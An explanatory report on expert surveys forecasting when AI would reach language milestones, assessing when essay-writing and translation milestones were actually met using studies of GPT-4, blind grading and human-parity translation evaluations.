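# Expert survey forecasts of language milestones in AI, and how they turned out

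## What the surveys asked and how to read their dates

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences estimate when machines will be able to do various kinds of work. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with co-authors from several other institutions. Its broadest questions are about when machines will outdo people at everything. Roughly thirty narrower questions, which the organisers call milestones, cover tasks such as folding laundry, winning at poker and proving publishable theorems. About a third of the milestones involve language, such as writing a good school essay, translating as well as a bilingual amateur, doing the work of a bank's telephone staff or writing a bestseller.

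The narrow questions have an advantage over the broad ones because many of their dates have already passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that the 2016 respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least even odds of being reached within ten years, and noted that such forecasts would eventually provide evidence of how reliable the experts were. That ten-year period ended in the summer of 2026.

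The forecasts are hard to check. The 2016 answers about a single milestone can give an expected year of 2021, 2023 or 2026, depending on which half of the respondents one uses and how one averages their answers. The outcomes are also hard to date, because a machine may meet a loose reading of a milestone years before it meets a strict one.

### Feasible, not adopted

Every milestone date in the ESPAI series depends on the definition of "feasible". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in "less than a year". Respondents were asked to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. A milestone can therefore be reached without anyone noticing, before any bank replaces an operator or any publisher prints an AI-written novel. A public demonstration shows that a task was feasible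 by that day, but not how much earlier it became feasible.

The broad questions use two further definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, with no human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. Full automation of labor means that for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude cases where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern what is possible rather than what employers adopt. Respondents have consistently put full automation more than sixty years after HLMI, though the two sound similar, and this gap matters for their views on an AI takeoff.

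The published charts show milestones, occupations and HLMI side by side, which makes these kinds of question easy to mix up, and AI Impacts warns against confusing them. Machines should be able to do a narrow task before they can do an occupation with a similar name, because an occupation includes many tasks. For example, the 2017 paper labels one milestone "Telephone Banking Operator", but respondents read a description of a service that a machine provides, which did not mention automating the whole job.

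### Who answered

The first survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. The organisers wrote to 1,634 researchers who had papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about it. Each respondent forecast the timing of four milestones drawn at random from the 32, so the bestselling novel received 27 answers, the school essay 42, and no language milestone in the table below more than 47.

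To check how well the sample represented the field, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents. Respondents had fewer citations on average (2,741 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Grace and colleagues call these differences small. The differences do suggest that the sample leans towards younger researchers, although neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

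Three years later, a partly overlapping team ran a related survey outside the ESPAI series, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). They contacted all 2,652 authors at the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences and received 524 replies (20%), of which only 296 were usable for forecasting. Most replies came in September and October 2019, and some came in March 2020, after a technical error had left part of the sample without several questions. The team also recontacted the 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers, too few to draw strong conclusions about individual milestones.

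The 2019 survey worded its milestones differently from the other surveys, which affects its dates. It asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", because a public achievement is easier to verify than a hidden ability. It also made the essay harder (ten pages for a college class) and required the novel to reach the bestseller list, where the 2016 survey had asked only for one good enough to do so. It kept the essay, the novel, translation, telephone banking, transcription and reading aloud, but dropped the three question-answering tasks and the newly discovered language. Because the 2019 milestones were harder to meet, Zhang and colleagues note, a 2019 date earlier than the 2016 one shows that researchers had changed their minds. A later date might only reflect the stricter wording.

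ESPAI ran again in 2022 with the original wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes both that survey and the next one. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, 738 authors from NeurIPS and ICML took part (17% of those contacted), and 536 finished. The questionnaire repeated every 2016 task, even those the organisers might have judged already achieved. This was sensible for comparing years, but it means that some of the 2022 forecasts concern things that had arguably already happened.

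For the October 2023 survey, the organisers widened the pool to six venues by adding ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 1,607 of the 20,066 addresses bounced and the remaining 18,459 yielded 2,778 replies, a rate of 15%. After a pilot comparing paid with unpaid invitations, the organisers offered everyone $50. The list of tasks grew to 39, including all the old ones. Each respondent again estimated dates for four tasks, but the larger sample produced around 250 estimates per task, roughly six times as many as in 2016. The NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample gave answers much like those of the whole sample, so the change of venues probably explains little of the change in forecasts between the two years.

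A fourth survey followed in 2024, and its results came out in September 2026.

A limitation of all the surveys in the series is that the respondents are experts in building AI systems, while several of the milestones depend on other people's standards, such as what a history teacher marks highly, what annoys a bank's customers, or what sells. A machine-learning researcher may know how fast models improve and still have a poor sense of how good a bestseller has to be.

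### Two ways to ask when

For each milestone, the organisers put the question in one of two forms. In the fixed-probability form, respondents estimated how many years would pass until the chance that the task was feasible reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The supplement to the 2017 paper gives the middle figure as 25 years, but both the fuller AI Impacts report and the 2019 team give 20.) The 2019 survey used 1, 5 and 10 years instead, so that its forecasts would soon come due.

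The two question forms are logically equivalent, since each picks out three points on the same rising curve of probability over time. But on most questions, respondents who give probabilities imply later dates than those who give years, and the gap has persisted from survey to survey. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), which reported the first results of the 2022 survey a day after it closed, found the gap again, with 29 years until HLMI from respondents who gave years and 46 from those who gave probabilities.

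The essay milestone shows how much the form of the question matters. In 2016, the median respondent to the fixed-probability form gave even odds within 7 years, by 2023. The median respondent to the fixed-years form gave a 25% chance within ten years and 50% within twenty, by 2036. The published date of 2026 combines the two groups' answers, and perhaps few individual respondents held it.

### From three answers to one date

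The organisers build the headline forecast in three steps. They first fit a continuous curve to each person's answers. These answers form three pairs (*t*, *p*), where *p* is the chance that the task is feasible within *t* years. The curve comes from the gamma family, a standard set of distributions for waiting times with a long right tail. Its cumulative form *F*(*t*) rises from 0 towards 1 and depends on a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The organisers choose the *k* and *θ* that minimise the sum of (*F*(*t*) − *p*)² over the three pairs. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, it usually passes near the three points without touching them all.

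Next they average all the individual curves year by year, whichever form of the question each person answered. The headline forecast is the year in which this mean curve reaches 50%.

The raw median skips all of this. It is the middle answer among people who received the fixed-probability form, for the 50% line only.

The factoid milestone in the 2016 survey is for AI to answer easily googled questions (what is the poison in an oleander?) better than an expert with internet access. Respondents to the fixed-probability form gave medians of 3, 5 and 10 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, so the raw median is 5 years, or 2021. Respondents to the fixed-years form gave median chances of 50% within ten years, 82.5% within twenty and 99% within fifty, which puts their 50% date at 2026. Fitting a curve changes little by itself. For someone who answered exactly 3, 5 and 10, the best-fitting gamma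 curve gives roughly 14%, 47% and 94% at those years and crosses 50% after about 5.2 years. The headline forecast is later, at 7.2 years, or 2023, because averaging the curves brings in the fixed-years group and gives weight to people with very late dates, whom a median would ignore.

Neither number is the correct one. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form of question gives more accurate answers, so they averaged over both. That was reasonable given the lack of guidance, but a critic can still accurately quote 2021 and a defender 2023.

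The dates also depend on how the answers are averaged. Zhang and colleagues fit the same gamma curves, then take the median *k* and the median *θ* across respondents and draw a single curve from that pair. They cite evidence that this method is more accurate, and it is less sensitive to outliers. Applied to the same 2016 answers, it moves the date for the bestselling novel from 2049 to 2059, and the date for beating professional testers at all Atari games from about 2025 to late 2033. When two publications give different dates from the 2016 survey for the same milestone, the averaging method is the first thing to check.

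Both methods assume that every milestone will eventually be reached, which matters most for the late milestones. A gamma curve always rises to 100%, so it can't represent a respondent's view that a machine may never write a bestseller.

If the experts' probabilities were well judged, about half of the milestones would arrive before their 50% dates and half after. A single early arrival is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters were too cautious. Several early arrivals are stronger evidence, but not as strong as their number suggests, because one advance in language models can make essays, translation and question answering possible at about the same time.

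### The dates themselves

The table gives the forecast dates for language milestones from the 2016 and 2019 surveys. The numbers in brackets are years from the survey. Adding them to 2016 or 2019 and rounding gives the calendar year, and the same method gives the dates in the 2017 paper's abstract. The "Chance by 2026" column gives the median answer to the fixed-years form of the 2016 question.

| Milestone | 2016 headline | 2016 raw median | Chance by 2026 | 2019 averaged date | 2019 raw median |
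|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay (college essay in 2019) | 2026 (9.6) | 2023 (7) | 25% | | 2029 (10) |
| Translation as good as a fluent amateur's | 2024 (8) | 2023 (7) | 50% | | 2024 (5) |
| Factoid questions | 2023 (7.2) | 2021 (5) | 50% | not asked | not asked |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 (9.8) | 2026 (10) | 50% | not asked | not asked |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2026 (10) | 2026 (10) | 40% | not asked | not asked |
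| Telephone banking | 2024 (8.2) | 2022 (6) | 40% | | 2027 (8) |
| Transcribing speech | 2024 (7.8) | 2026 (10) | 65% | | 2024 (5) |
| Reading text aloud | 2025 (9) | 2026 (10) | 50% | | 2022 (3) |
| Bestselling novel | 2049 (33) | 2046 (30) | 1% | 2034 | 2034 (15) |
| Newly discovered language | 2033 (16.6) | 2036 (20) | 20% | not asked | not asked |

The 2016 headline dates come from Grace and colleagues, the other 2016 figures from AI Impacts, and the 2019 figures from Zhang and colleagues. The 2019 team used its own averaging method, so its averaged date for the novel should be compared with the 2059 that the same method gives for 2016. The blank cells under 2019 mark milestones whose averaged dates the paper plots on a chart. The table has no columns for 2022 and 2023 because the main text of the journal article on those surveys plots the dates for individual tasks on a chart without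 giving the numbers. The table has no column for 2024 either.

The headline forecast is later than the raw median for the essay, translation, factoid questions, telephone banking and the novel, but earlier for transcription, reading aloud, open-ended questions and the newly discovered language. Transcription also breaks the usual pattern between the two forms of the question. People who filled in chances gave 65% within ten years, while people who filled in years gave ten years for a 50% chance.

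Some cells are based on few answers, so a difference of a year or two between cells means very little. The raw median for the 2016 essay comes from only 20 people and the one for the novel from 15, and the middle half of those 15 answers runs from 12.5 to 50 years. In the fixed-years form, the median chance of a bestseller by 2026 was 1%, but the mean was 19% because a few people thought it quite likely.

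The 2022 and 2023 surveys do allow a comparison of direction. Grace and colleagues report that between those two years the expected date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Of the 18 tasks compared with 2016, however, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and 3 had earlier ones. This seems odd, since the newer surveys came after six or seven more years of progress.

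### What respondents had seen

Comparing each survey's date with those of the main language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it) helps explain what its respondents could know.

- May to June 2016: the first ESPAI, before any of the models below.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, which can write plausible paragraphs.
- September to October 2019: the main wave of the 2019 survey.
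- May 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3, a far larger model that can do many tasks from a few examples in its instructions.
- June to August 2022: the second ESPAI.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT, a free chat service, to the public.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- October 2023: the third ESPAI, with the fourth following in 2024.
- September 2026: OpenAI begins to roll out GPT-6 Astra, as AFP reported that month in "OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra", and Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, as Reuters reported in "Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5". Both are among the strongest models of late 2026.

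The 2022 respondents therefore answered with GPT-3 two years old and ChatGPT about four months away.

### When does a milestone count as reached?

Resolving a forecast means settling whether and when the event happened. The ESPAI definition of "feasible" includes no test for this, and for years nobody ran one. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the school essay, factoid questions and reading aloud might already be feasible, but that to their knowledge no one had tried recent models on those exact tasks.

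An example from outside language shows how hard it can be to decide whether a milestone has been met. One milestone in the 2016 survey was a program that beats the best human players of the strategy game StarCraft 2 at least half the time, given only a video of the screen. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server. Zhang and colleagues judged that the milestone had not been met, because AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players, though someone could argue that it met the spirit of the question.

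Each language milestone therefore gets two dates. The first defensible date is when a system first did the core of the task, on public evidence that a fair-minded sceptic would have to take seriously, even if some condition in the wording remained untested. The strict date is when public evidence first covered the whole wording, including the human standard of comparison, the range of material, and side conditions such as passing a plagiarism check. If no such evidence exists, the strict date stays open, no matter how likely it seems that a good laboratory could pass.

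Both dates refer to the system, not to the study that tested it. If a team publishes a test in 2024 of a model released in 2023, the success counts as 2023, since the question is when the task became feasible. The "less than a year" clause adds some uncertainty, because a model's release shows that the task was feasible by then, but the laboratory may have been able to build the model up to a year earlier. Outsiders can't observe that earlier date, so a forecast within a year of the outcome counts as on time.

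The 2019 forecasts need a stricter reading because a milestone had to be "achieved and made public." Somebody must have done the task and shown the result; it is not enough that a laboratory could have done it. For a novel that has to reach the *New York Times* list, readers must also have bought it.

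## Writing a high-school history essay

This milestone is reached when a machine writes a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. The organisers gave the sample question "How did the whaling industry affect the industrial revolution?" The wording does not specify the essay's length, the country or whether a person may pick the best of several drafts, and the last of these matters for the earliest trials.

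### 2023 or 2026

People cite two dates for the 2016 forecast. The headline forecast from Grace and colleagues was 9.6 years, which falls in the first days of 2026 if counted from the middle of the survey. The raw median of 7 years, or mid-2023, comes only from the 20 people who answered with years. The headline forecast is later because it also includes the more cautious people who answered with probabilities.

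Patrick Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts for the research group Rethink Priorities, lists the raw medians from the respondents who answered in years. These gave a machine a 10% chance of managing the essay within 2 years (by 2018), a 50% chance within 7 (by 2023) and a 90% chance within 15 (by 2031). Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), a magazine article that graded the same survey, also used the raw medians, which is why he could call the essay forecast exactly right.

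The organisers repeated the question in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and the raw median was 2025, according to Alexander. Respondents had taken some account of progress, since the expected wait had shrunk from seven years to three. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved from 2023 to 2025.

### Before GPT-4

In early 2021 the education website EduRef had a panel of professors set college assignments in US history, research methods, creative writing and law. GPT-3 and a group of undergraduates and recent graduates completed them, and the professors marked the papers without seeing the writers' names. TNW's *Who writes better essays* (2021) reported that GPT-3 got a B-minus for a history essay on American exceptionalism, where the human writers got a B and a C-plus. GPT-3 did about as well in law, got a C in research methods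 and failed creative writing.

The history grade is based on one essay, which GPT-3 wrote with human help. Sam Larson, who managed the project, had the model write two drafts and kept the one that read more like an essay, because the other usually just restated the question. The team also trimmed the text for length and repetition. A high-school teacher might have graded it more generously than a professor, but a B-minus isn't a high grade, and TNW mentions no plagiarism check.

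Levermore collected some of the conflicting anecdotes from ChatGPT's first months in the comments on the version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that he posted to the forum LessWrong. A high-school teacher had judged two ChatGPT history essays below average, at 9 out of 20 or lower, and a university essay on social policy had barely passed with 53. Levermore also cited a *Guardian* article in which academics claimed that ChatGPT's exam answers would earn full marks, but he discounted it because it gave no source and he would have expected more evidence if it were true.

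### GPT-4 and the Advanced Placement exams

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's results on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which test American high-school students on college-level material and are scored from 1 to 5. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored 5 in US History, in the top 11% or so of candidates, and 4 in World History. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 4 in both.

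These totals combine multiple-choice questions and written answers, so the written scores are a better guide to essay writing. GPT-4 earned 95% of the written points in US History and 91% in World History. OpenAI ran each 2022 question once, without tuning the prompt, and paid one or two contractors with experience of grading such essays to mark the answers. The prompt included a high-scoring sample essay from a different exam to encourage the model to write at length.

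The exam questions may have been in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI searched the data for 50-character snippets of each question and found matches for four of the five written questions in US History and three of the five in World History. GPT-4 got full marks on the one US History question without a match and 80% on the two World History questions without one, but three questions are too few to settle much. A match shows only that the question was in the data, though a sample answer could easily have been there too.

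GPT-4 did badly on the AP English exams, scoring 2 on both. It earned 53% of the written points in English Language and 39% in English Literature. The gap between its English and history results suggests that its history marks depended more on knowing the facts and covering the points graders look for than on writing well. That is enough for this milestone, because the essay is for a history class.

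OpenAI had an interest in the result. Herbold and co-authors, whose own experiment is described next, objected that OpenAI had not published the graded answers or said how closely its graders agreed. They added that the sample essay and structured template in the prompt could have influenced the answers.

### Teachers mark the essays blind

*A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023) used schoolteachers as graders. The team took 90 topics, each with one student's essay, from an online forum where high-school students post essays in English for feedback. ChatGPT then wrote two essays on each topic, one with GPT-3.5 and one with GPT-4, both in the versions of 22 March 2023. The prompt asked only for an essay of about 200 words.

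The graders were 111 teachers from German secondary schools who had signed up for a training session about ChatGPT. Each saw up to six essays, without knowing who or what had written them, and scored them from 0 to 6 on seven criteria, including logic, completeness and language. This produced 658 ratings of 270 essays, and the graders agreed closely.

| Writer | Average score (0–6) | Language mastery | Logic and composition |
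|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.69 | 3.90 | 3.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.36 | 5.03 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4 | 4.68 | 5.25 | 4.64 |

On average, both models scored higher than the students on every criterion, with the widest gap in language mastery, even though their essays were about 90 words shorter. If the students' scores followed a bell curve with the standard deviation that Herbold and colleagues report (1.26), the average GPT-3.5 essay would be at about the 70th percentile of the students' scores and the average GPT-4 essay at about the 78th. Whether those scores would count as "high grades" depends on the school.

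The comparison somewhat favors the models because the students weren't native English speakers. Herbold and colleagues reply that native speakers on the forum had helped with revisions, and that non-native writers should be no worse at finding arguments. The topics were also easier for a model than history would be. An essay on whether schools should teach cooperation or competition needs few facts, so the models' tendency to invent them did little harm. An essay on whaling would give them more opportunities to do so. The team did not run the essays through a plagiarism checker or AI detector.

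### GPT-4 sits a university exam

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing the whole task, though at a higher level and in another subject. In the summer of 2023, the researchers, who were at the University of Reading, created 33 fictitious students and submitted 63 sets of answers written entirely by GPT-4 to take-home exams in five modules of the psychology degree. The markers, who were academic staff and trained PhD students, did not know about the experiment and marked these scripts anonymously among more than a thousand real ones.

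The team made little effort to disguise the AI-generated answers. They pasted in the exam question, asked for references within the text, and submitted the output after only deleting stray reference lists and adding basic formatting. Where several fictitious students answered the same question, the team pressed "regenerate" to get new answers and discarded none. Seventeen of the submissions were single essays of up to 1,500 words, and the other 46 were sets of short answers.

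Markers flagged 4 of the 63 GPT-4 submissions for any suspected misconduct, leaving 94% undetected, and mentioned AI in only 2 of the 4. All four were short-answer scripts, so none of the 17 essays were flagged. On average, GPT-4's grades were just over half a degree class higher than the students', or a little more than five marks out of a hundred. Only 16% of student submissions beat the median AI grade on the same module.

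GPT-4 did worse than the students in the only final-year module, where its submissions fell towards the bottom of the range. There were only three, too few to show that final-year work was beyond it. The team left the four detected submissions out of the grade comparison, but with so few the effect should be small. Scarfe and colleagues think some of the real students probably used ChatGPT themselves, which would affect the comparison in a direction nobody can determine.

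A less controlled trial from 2023 supports the same conclusion. Maya Bodnick, a Harvard student, gave her instructors essays by GPT-4 for seven first-year courses. According to Slow Boring's *ChatGPT goes to Harvard*, she told them that each essay might be hers or GPT-4's, combined several responses to reach the required length, and asked them to ignore the missing citations. Waiving the citations made the task easier. The Decoder's *GPT-4 passes first Harvard semester in humanities and social sciences experiment* lists the grades as three As, an A-minus, a B, a B-minus and a pass.

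Later work adds only limited evidence. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 guide for educators, treats it as established that ChatGPT writes essays comparable in quality to people's, and relies on the Reading experiment to show that markers rarely notice. *Can I Do Better Than AI*, from 2026, compared one literature review by ChatGPT-4o with one by a third-year medical student. The model took 15 minutes and the student 452, and all 42 of the model's references were real, whereas earlier versions had invented references. But the model marked its own work, scoring it 85%, and it reached the target length only when the researchers broke the task into twelve steps.

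### Plagiarism checkers and AI detectors

The plagiarism checkers that schools had in 2016 compared an essay with a large store of web pages, publications and earlier student work, and reported how much of the text matched. They could catch copying, but a language model composes its answer one word at a time from learned probabilities, so long passages seldom match any stored document. Herbold and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT's essays did not resemble the students' essays on the same topics at all.

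AI detectors have no store of documents to search, so some look at how predictable the wording is, as *AI Detection plagiarism and school appeals* (2023), an Australian paper for schools, explains. For each word, the detector estimates which words were most likely to appear at that point. It flags the text if a very high share of the actual words are the most likely ones, because a person usually makes more unlikely choices.

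The exam system in the Reading experiment checked each essay for plagiarism by scoring its similarity to a large database of outside sources. It flagged none of the 17 AI essays. The university had no AI detector in its exam software, so Scarfe and colleagues could not say whether one would have caught them.

AI detectors reached schools almost as soon as ChatGPT did. In January 2023, Education Week (2023) described detection tools for teachers and warned that they made mistakes, the worst being to accuse an honest student. Early detectors performed poorly. Scarfe and colleagues recount that OpenAI's detector recognised only 26% of AI-written text before the company quietly withdrew it. Turnitin, a large supplier of plagiarism software, first claimed to catch 97% of ChatGPT's writing with a false-alarm rate below 1%, then admitted that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory.

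Detectors do better on text that nobody has edited. The 2025 guide calls them "quite effective" on ChatGPT's raw output, contrary to the popular view. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, published in 2026, first tested the detector GPTZero on essays of known origin. The median probability of human authorship was 0.93 for essays written by people and 0.01 for essays written wholly by AI. On real applications, GPTZero rated 12.3% of essays from 2023–24 as more likely AI than human, compared with 2.7% of those from 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed. Hardly any of the earlier applicants could have used such a tool, so 2.7% is roughly GPTZero's false-alarm rate on this kind of essay.

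The same unedited essay could pass a plagiarism checker and fail an AI detector, so the date of the milestone depends on which of them the wording means. The plagiarism checker is the better reading. Respondents in 2016 had no AI detectors to think of, and the condition's obvious purpose at the time was to rule out a program that finds an existing essay on the web and hands it in. Some companies now sell both tests in one product, which a teacher in 2026 might call a plagiarism detector, but a forecast should be judged by what its words meant when the forecaster answered.

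### Why Levermore and Alexander disagreed

Levermore marked the essay milestone "FALSE" as of February 2023, while Alexander's June 2023 table gives 2023 as the year it happened. They could both be right, because the milestone may have been met between February and June. GPT-4 came out in that period, about two weeks after Levermore published on 1 March.

Levermore and Alexander also used different standards of proof. Levermore counted a task as feasible only if an AI system had publicly done it, and he admits that this probably makes his count of achieved milestones too low. He followed the milestone's wording, which includes high grades and a plagiarism condition, and his direct evidence was a teacher's grade of 9 out of 20. Alexander used a panel of judges and describes his grading as subjective. He dates the essay to 2023 but the other text milestones he credits to ChatGPT to 2022, which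 suggests that he had GPT-4 in mind for the essay. Yet his article opens by saying that AI started writing high-school essays "last year", meaning 2022.

Levermore's verdict was reasonable given the evidence available that winter, but it now looks too strict, because later tests showed that GPT-3.5 was better than two badly marked essays had suggested.

### Dating the essay

The earliest defensible date for this milestone is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a study by Herbold and colleagues, teachers marking blind rated its GPT-3.5 essays well above those of students, and the same model scored 4 on both AP history exams. The study tested the March 2023 version, so the November date assumes that OpenAI's updates over the winter made no great difference. The 2021 GPT-3 trial doesn't count, because the model got a B-minus and had help with drafts.

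On a strict reading, AI reached this milestone in March 2023, with GPT-4. Its written answers on AP history exams earned over 90% of the points. Markers at the University of Reading, who had a text-matching score for each essay, flagged none of its 17 essays. Fourteen of those were for a second-year module in which GPT-4's median grade was higher than the students'. Nobody has tested both requirements together by running graded high-school history essays through a plagiarism checker. This gap in the evidence is small, though, because text matching works the same way in any subject.

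The table shows how many years too late each forecast was, counting from the middle of each survey.

| Forecast | Even odds by | Too late by, if reached November 2022 | Too late by, if reached March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 raw median | mid-2023 | 0.5 years | 0.2 years |
| 2016 headline | start of 2026 | 3.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 2016 median of those who gave chances | mid-2036 | 13.5 years | 13.2 years |
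| 2022 raw median | mid-2025 | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |

Only the 2016 raw median was on time. The choice between the two resolution dates changes each error by only about a third of a year, while the choice of published forecast changes it by up to thirteen years. Twenty people happened to produce a very good median, but the rest of the sample, who answered the same question in another form, missed by more than a decade.

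If AI detectors do count, the milestone has no strict date yet, because no published test has shown a machine's history essay both earning high grades and getting past a good detector. Machines may well be able to do both. Scarfe and colleagues mention programs that rewrite AI text to escape detection, and a theoretical argument that detection must get harder as models improve. If detectors count, then as of October 2026 the 2016 raw median was more than three years too early, and the 2016 headline and the 2022 median were each about one year too early.

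The 2019 survey's raw median forecast for the ten-page college essay was 2029, which has not yet arrived. The best evidence so far on work of that length is the medical literature review that ChatGPT marked itself, which isn't enough to establish whether AI has reached the milestone.

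## Translating as well as a fluent amateur, and translating an unknown language

To meet the translation milestone, a machine has to translate as well as a person who is "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". It has to do this for most types of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic, which the organisers named as difficult.

Most machine translation research is a poor test of this milestone. Most tests compare machines with professional translators, so a machine that loses may still translate as well as the milestone's amateur. Most tests also cover only a few languages and one type of text, usually news, so a win doesn't show that a machine can handle the range of languages and texts the milestone requires.

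### Forecasts of 2023, 2024 and 2027

In 2016, 42 respondents forecast when AI would reach the translation milestone. Grace and colleagues report a headline forecast of 2024 and a raw median of 2023. AI Impacts also published figures for earlier and later dates. Respondents who answered in years gave medians of 3 years for a 10% chance and 15 years (2031) for a 90% chance, while those who answered in probabilities gave a 50% chance within ten years and 65% within twenty (2036). The two groups disagreed most about the later dates.

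In the summer of 2022 the raw median was 2027, according to Alexander. Over six years, the expected wait had shrunk only from seven years to five. Grace and colleagues listed the tasks that respondents to the 2023 survey expected to take more than ten years, and none was a translation task.

### Google's neural system, 2016

The 2016 respondents answered just before the main commercial translation systems began switching to neural networks. Until then, these systems translated sentences in pieces, choosing from a large table of stored phrases and fitting the results together. A neural system reads the whole sentence, then produces the translation one word, or part of a word, at a time. Wu, Schuster and colleagues described Google's neural system in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* in September 2016, about three months after the survey closed.

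People fluent in both languages scored translations of isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. From French into English, the neural system averaged 5.34 and the human translations 5.40. From Chinese into English, the neural system averaged 4.26, the human translations 4.64, and the old phrase-based system 3.69. The neural system had closed most of the gap between the phrase-based system and the human translations in French, and about 60% of it in Chinese.

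Wu and colleagues concluded that their system approached the accuracy of "average bilingual human translators" on some of their test sets. That is close to the milestone's standard, and for French and Spanish alone, a generous judge could have called the task nearly done in 2016, but Chinese translation still fell well short. The test sentences were also short and simple, and the raters saw each one without the surrounding text.

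### Microsoft's claim of parity in Chinese

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) at Microsoft made the best-known claim of human parity in *Achieving Human Parity on Chinese to English News Translation*. They considered a machine to have reached parity if raters' scores for its translations did not differ statistically significantly from their scores for human translations of the same text. Bilingual crowd workers read each Chinese sentence and rated an English translation of it from 0 to 100, without seeing the surrounding sentences. The sentences came from the 2017 test set of WMT, an annual machine translation conference where research teams translate the same texts and the organisers compare the results.

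Microsoft's best systems scored level with new translations the team commissioned from professionals, and significantly higher than crowdsourced translations by non-professionals. The comparison with non-professionals bears more directly on the milestone, though the press reported the one with professionals.

Two groups retested the claim within months. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's output and human translations, showing some of them single sentences and others whole articles. When judging which version better preserved the meaning, the translators who saw single sentences chose the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw whole articles chose the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%. Both sets of translators preferred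 the human version on fluency.

Judging a translation one sentence at a time can miss errors, because each English sentence can look fine even when the article as a whole makes little sense. A system that translates each sentence separately may give a company two different names in one article, or start calling a woman "he" halfway through. Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so the translator has to work it out from earlier sentences.

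Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found a different problem in *Attaining the Unattainable?* Half of the test set was English news that had been translated into Chinese, so the machine was partly translating English back into English. Translated prose tends to be simpler and closer in structure to its original language, which makes it easier to translate back. When they counted only articles originally written in Chinese, they found evidence that the machine had not reached parity. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human translations from machine ones.

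These replies are convincing about professionals but less so about amateurs, because neither team compared the system with unskilled bilinguals, and Microsoft's finding that its system beat the crowd's translations is still relevant. However, that finding comes from the same isolated sentences and partly back-translated text. The crowd workers may also have hurried, which would make them a lower standard than a careful amateur. The finding covers only one direction, one language pair and one type of text.

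### Czech, German and the return of the professionals

Czech was the next of the named languages. In *Transforming machine translation*, Popel, Tomkova and colleagues (2020) described a system called CUBBITT and compared its translations of English news into Czech with those of a professional agency. The judges did not know which translations were which, and this time they saw the sentences in context. They rated CUBBITT significantly better at preserving meaning and the agency better on fluency. In a separate test, most participants had trouble telling CUBBITT's translations from human ones.

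CUBBITT competed at WMT in 2018, so its ability dates from then. Popel and colleagues limited their claim to news and to accuracy of meaning. Being stronger on meaning than on fluency probably helps CUBBITT meet the milestone, because unskilled bilinguals also tend to write stiff sentences that follow the original too closely. Being less fluent than an agency therefore doesn't show that it was worse than an amateur.

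The organisers of WMT went further in 2019 and called one system's English-to-German news translations "super-human". A more careful method later cast doubt on rankings of this kind. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators, who could see the whole document, mark every error in the leading systems' output from WMT 2020, for English into German and Chinese into English. The translators labelled each error by type and severity, and a major error counted five times as much as a minor one. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking, and the professionals clearly preferred the human translations.

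As late as 2020, the best systems were worse than good professionals at translating news, the type of text they had the most training data for. They were plausibly better than amateurs, but almost no one had tested this.

### Language models and the question of range

The systems above were built specifically to translate. General language models such as GPT-4 learned to translate from their training text. They widened the range of material that machines could translate, because the same model could handle a legal notice, a chat message or a chapter of a novel, and could take a whole document at once.

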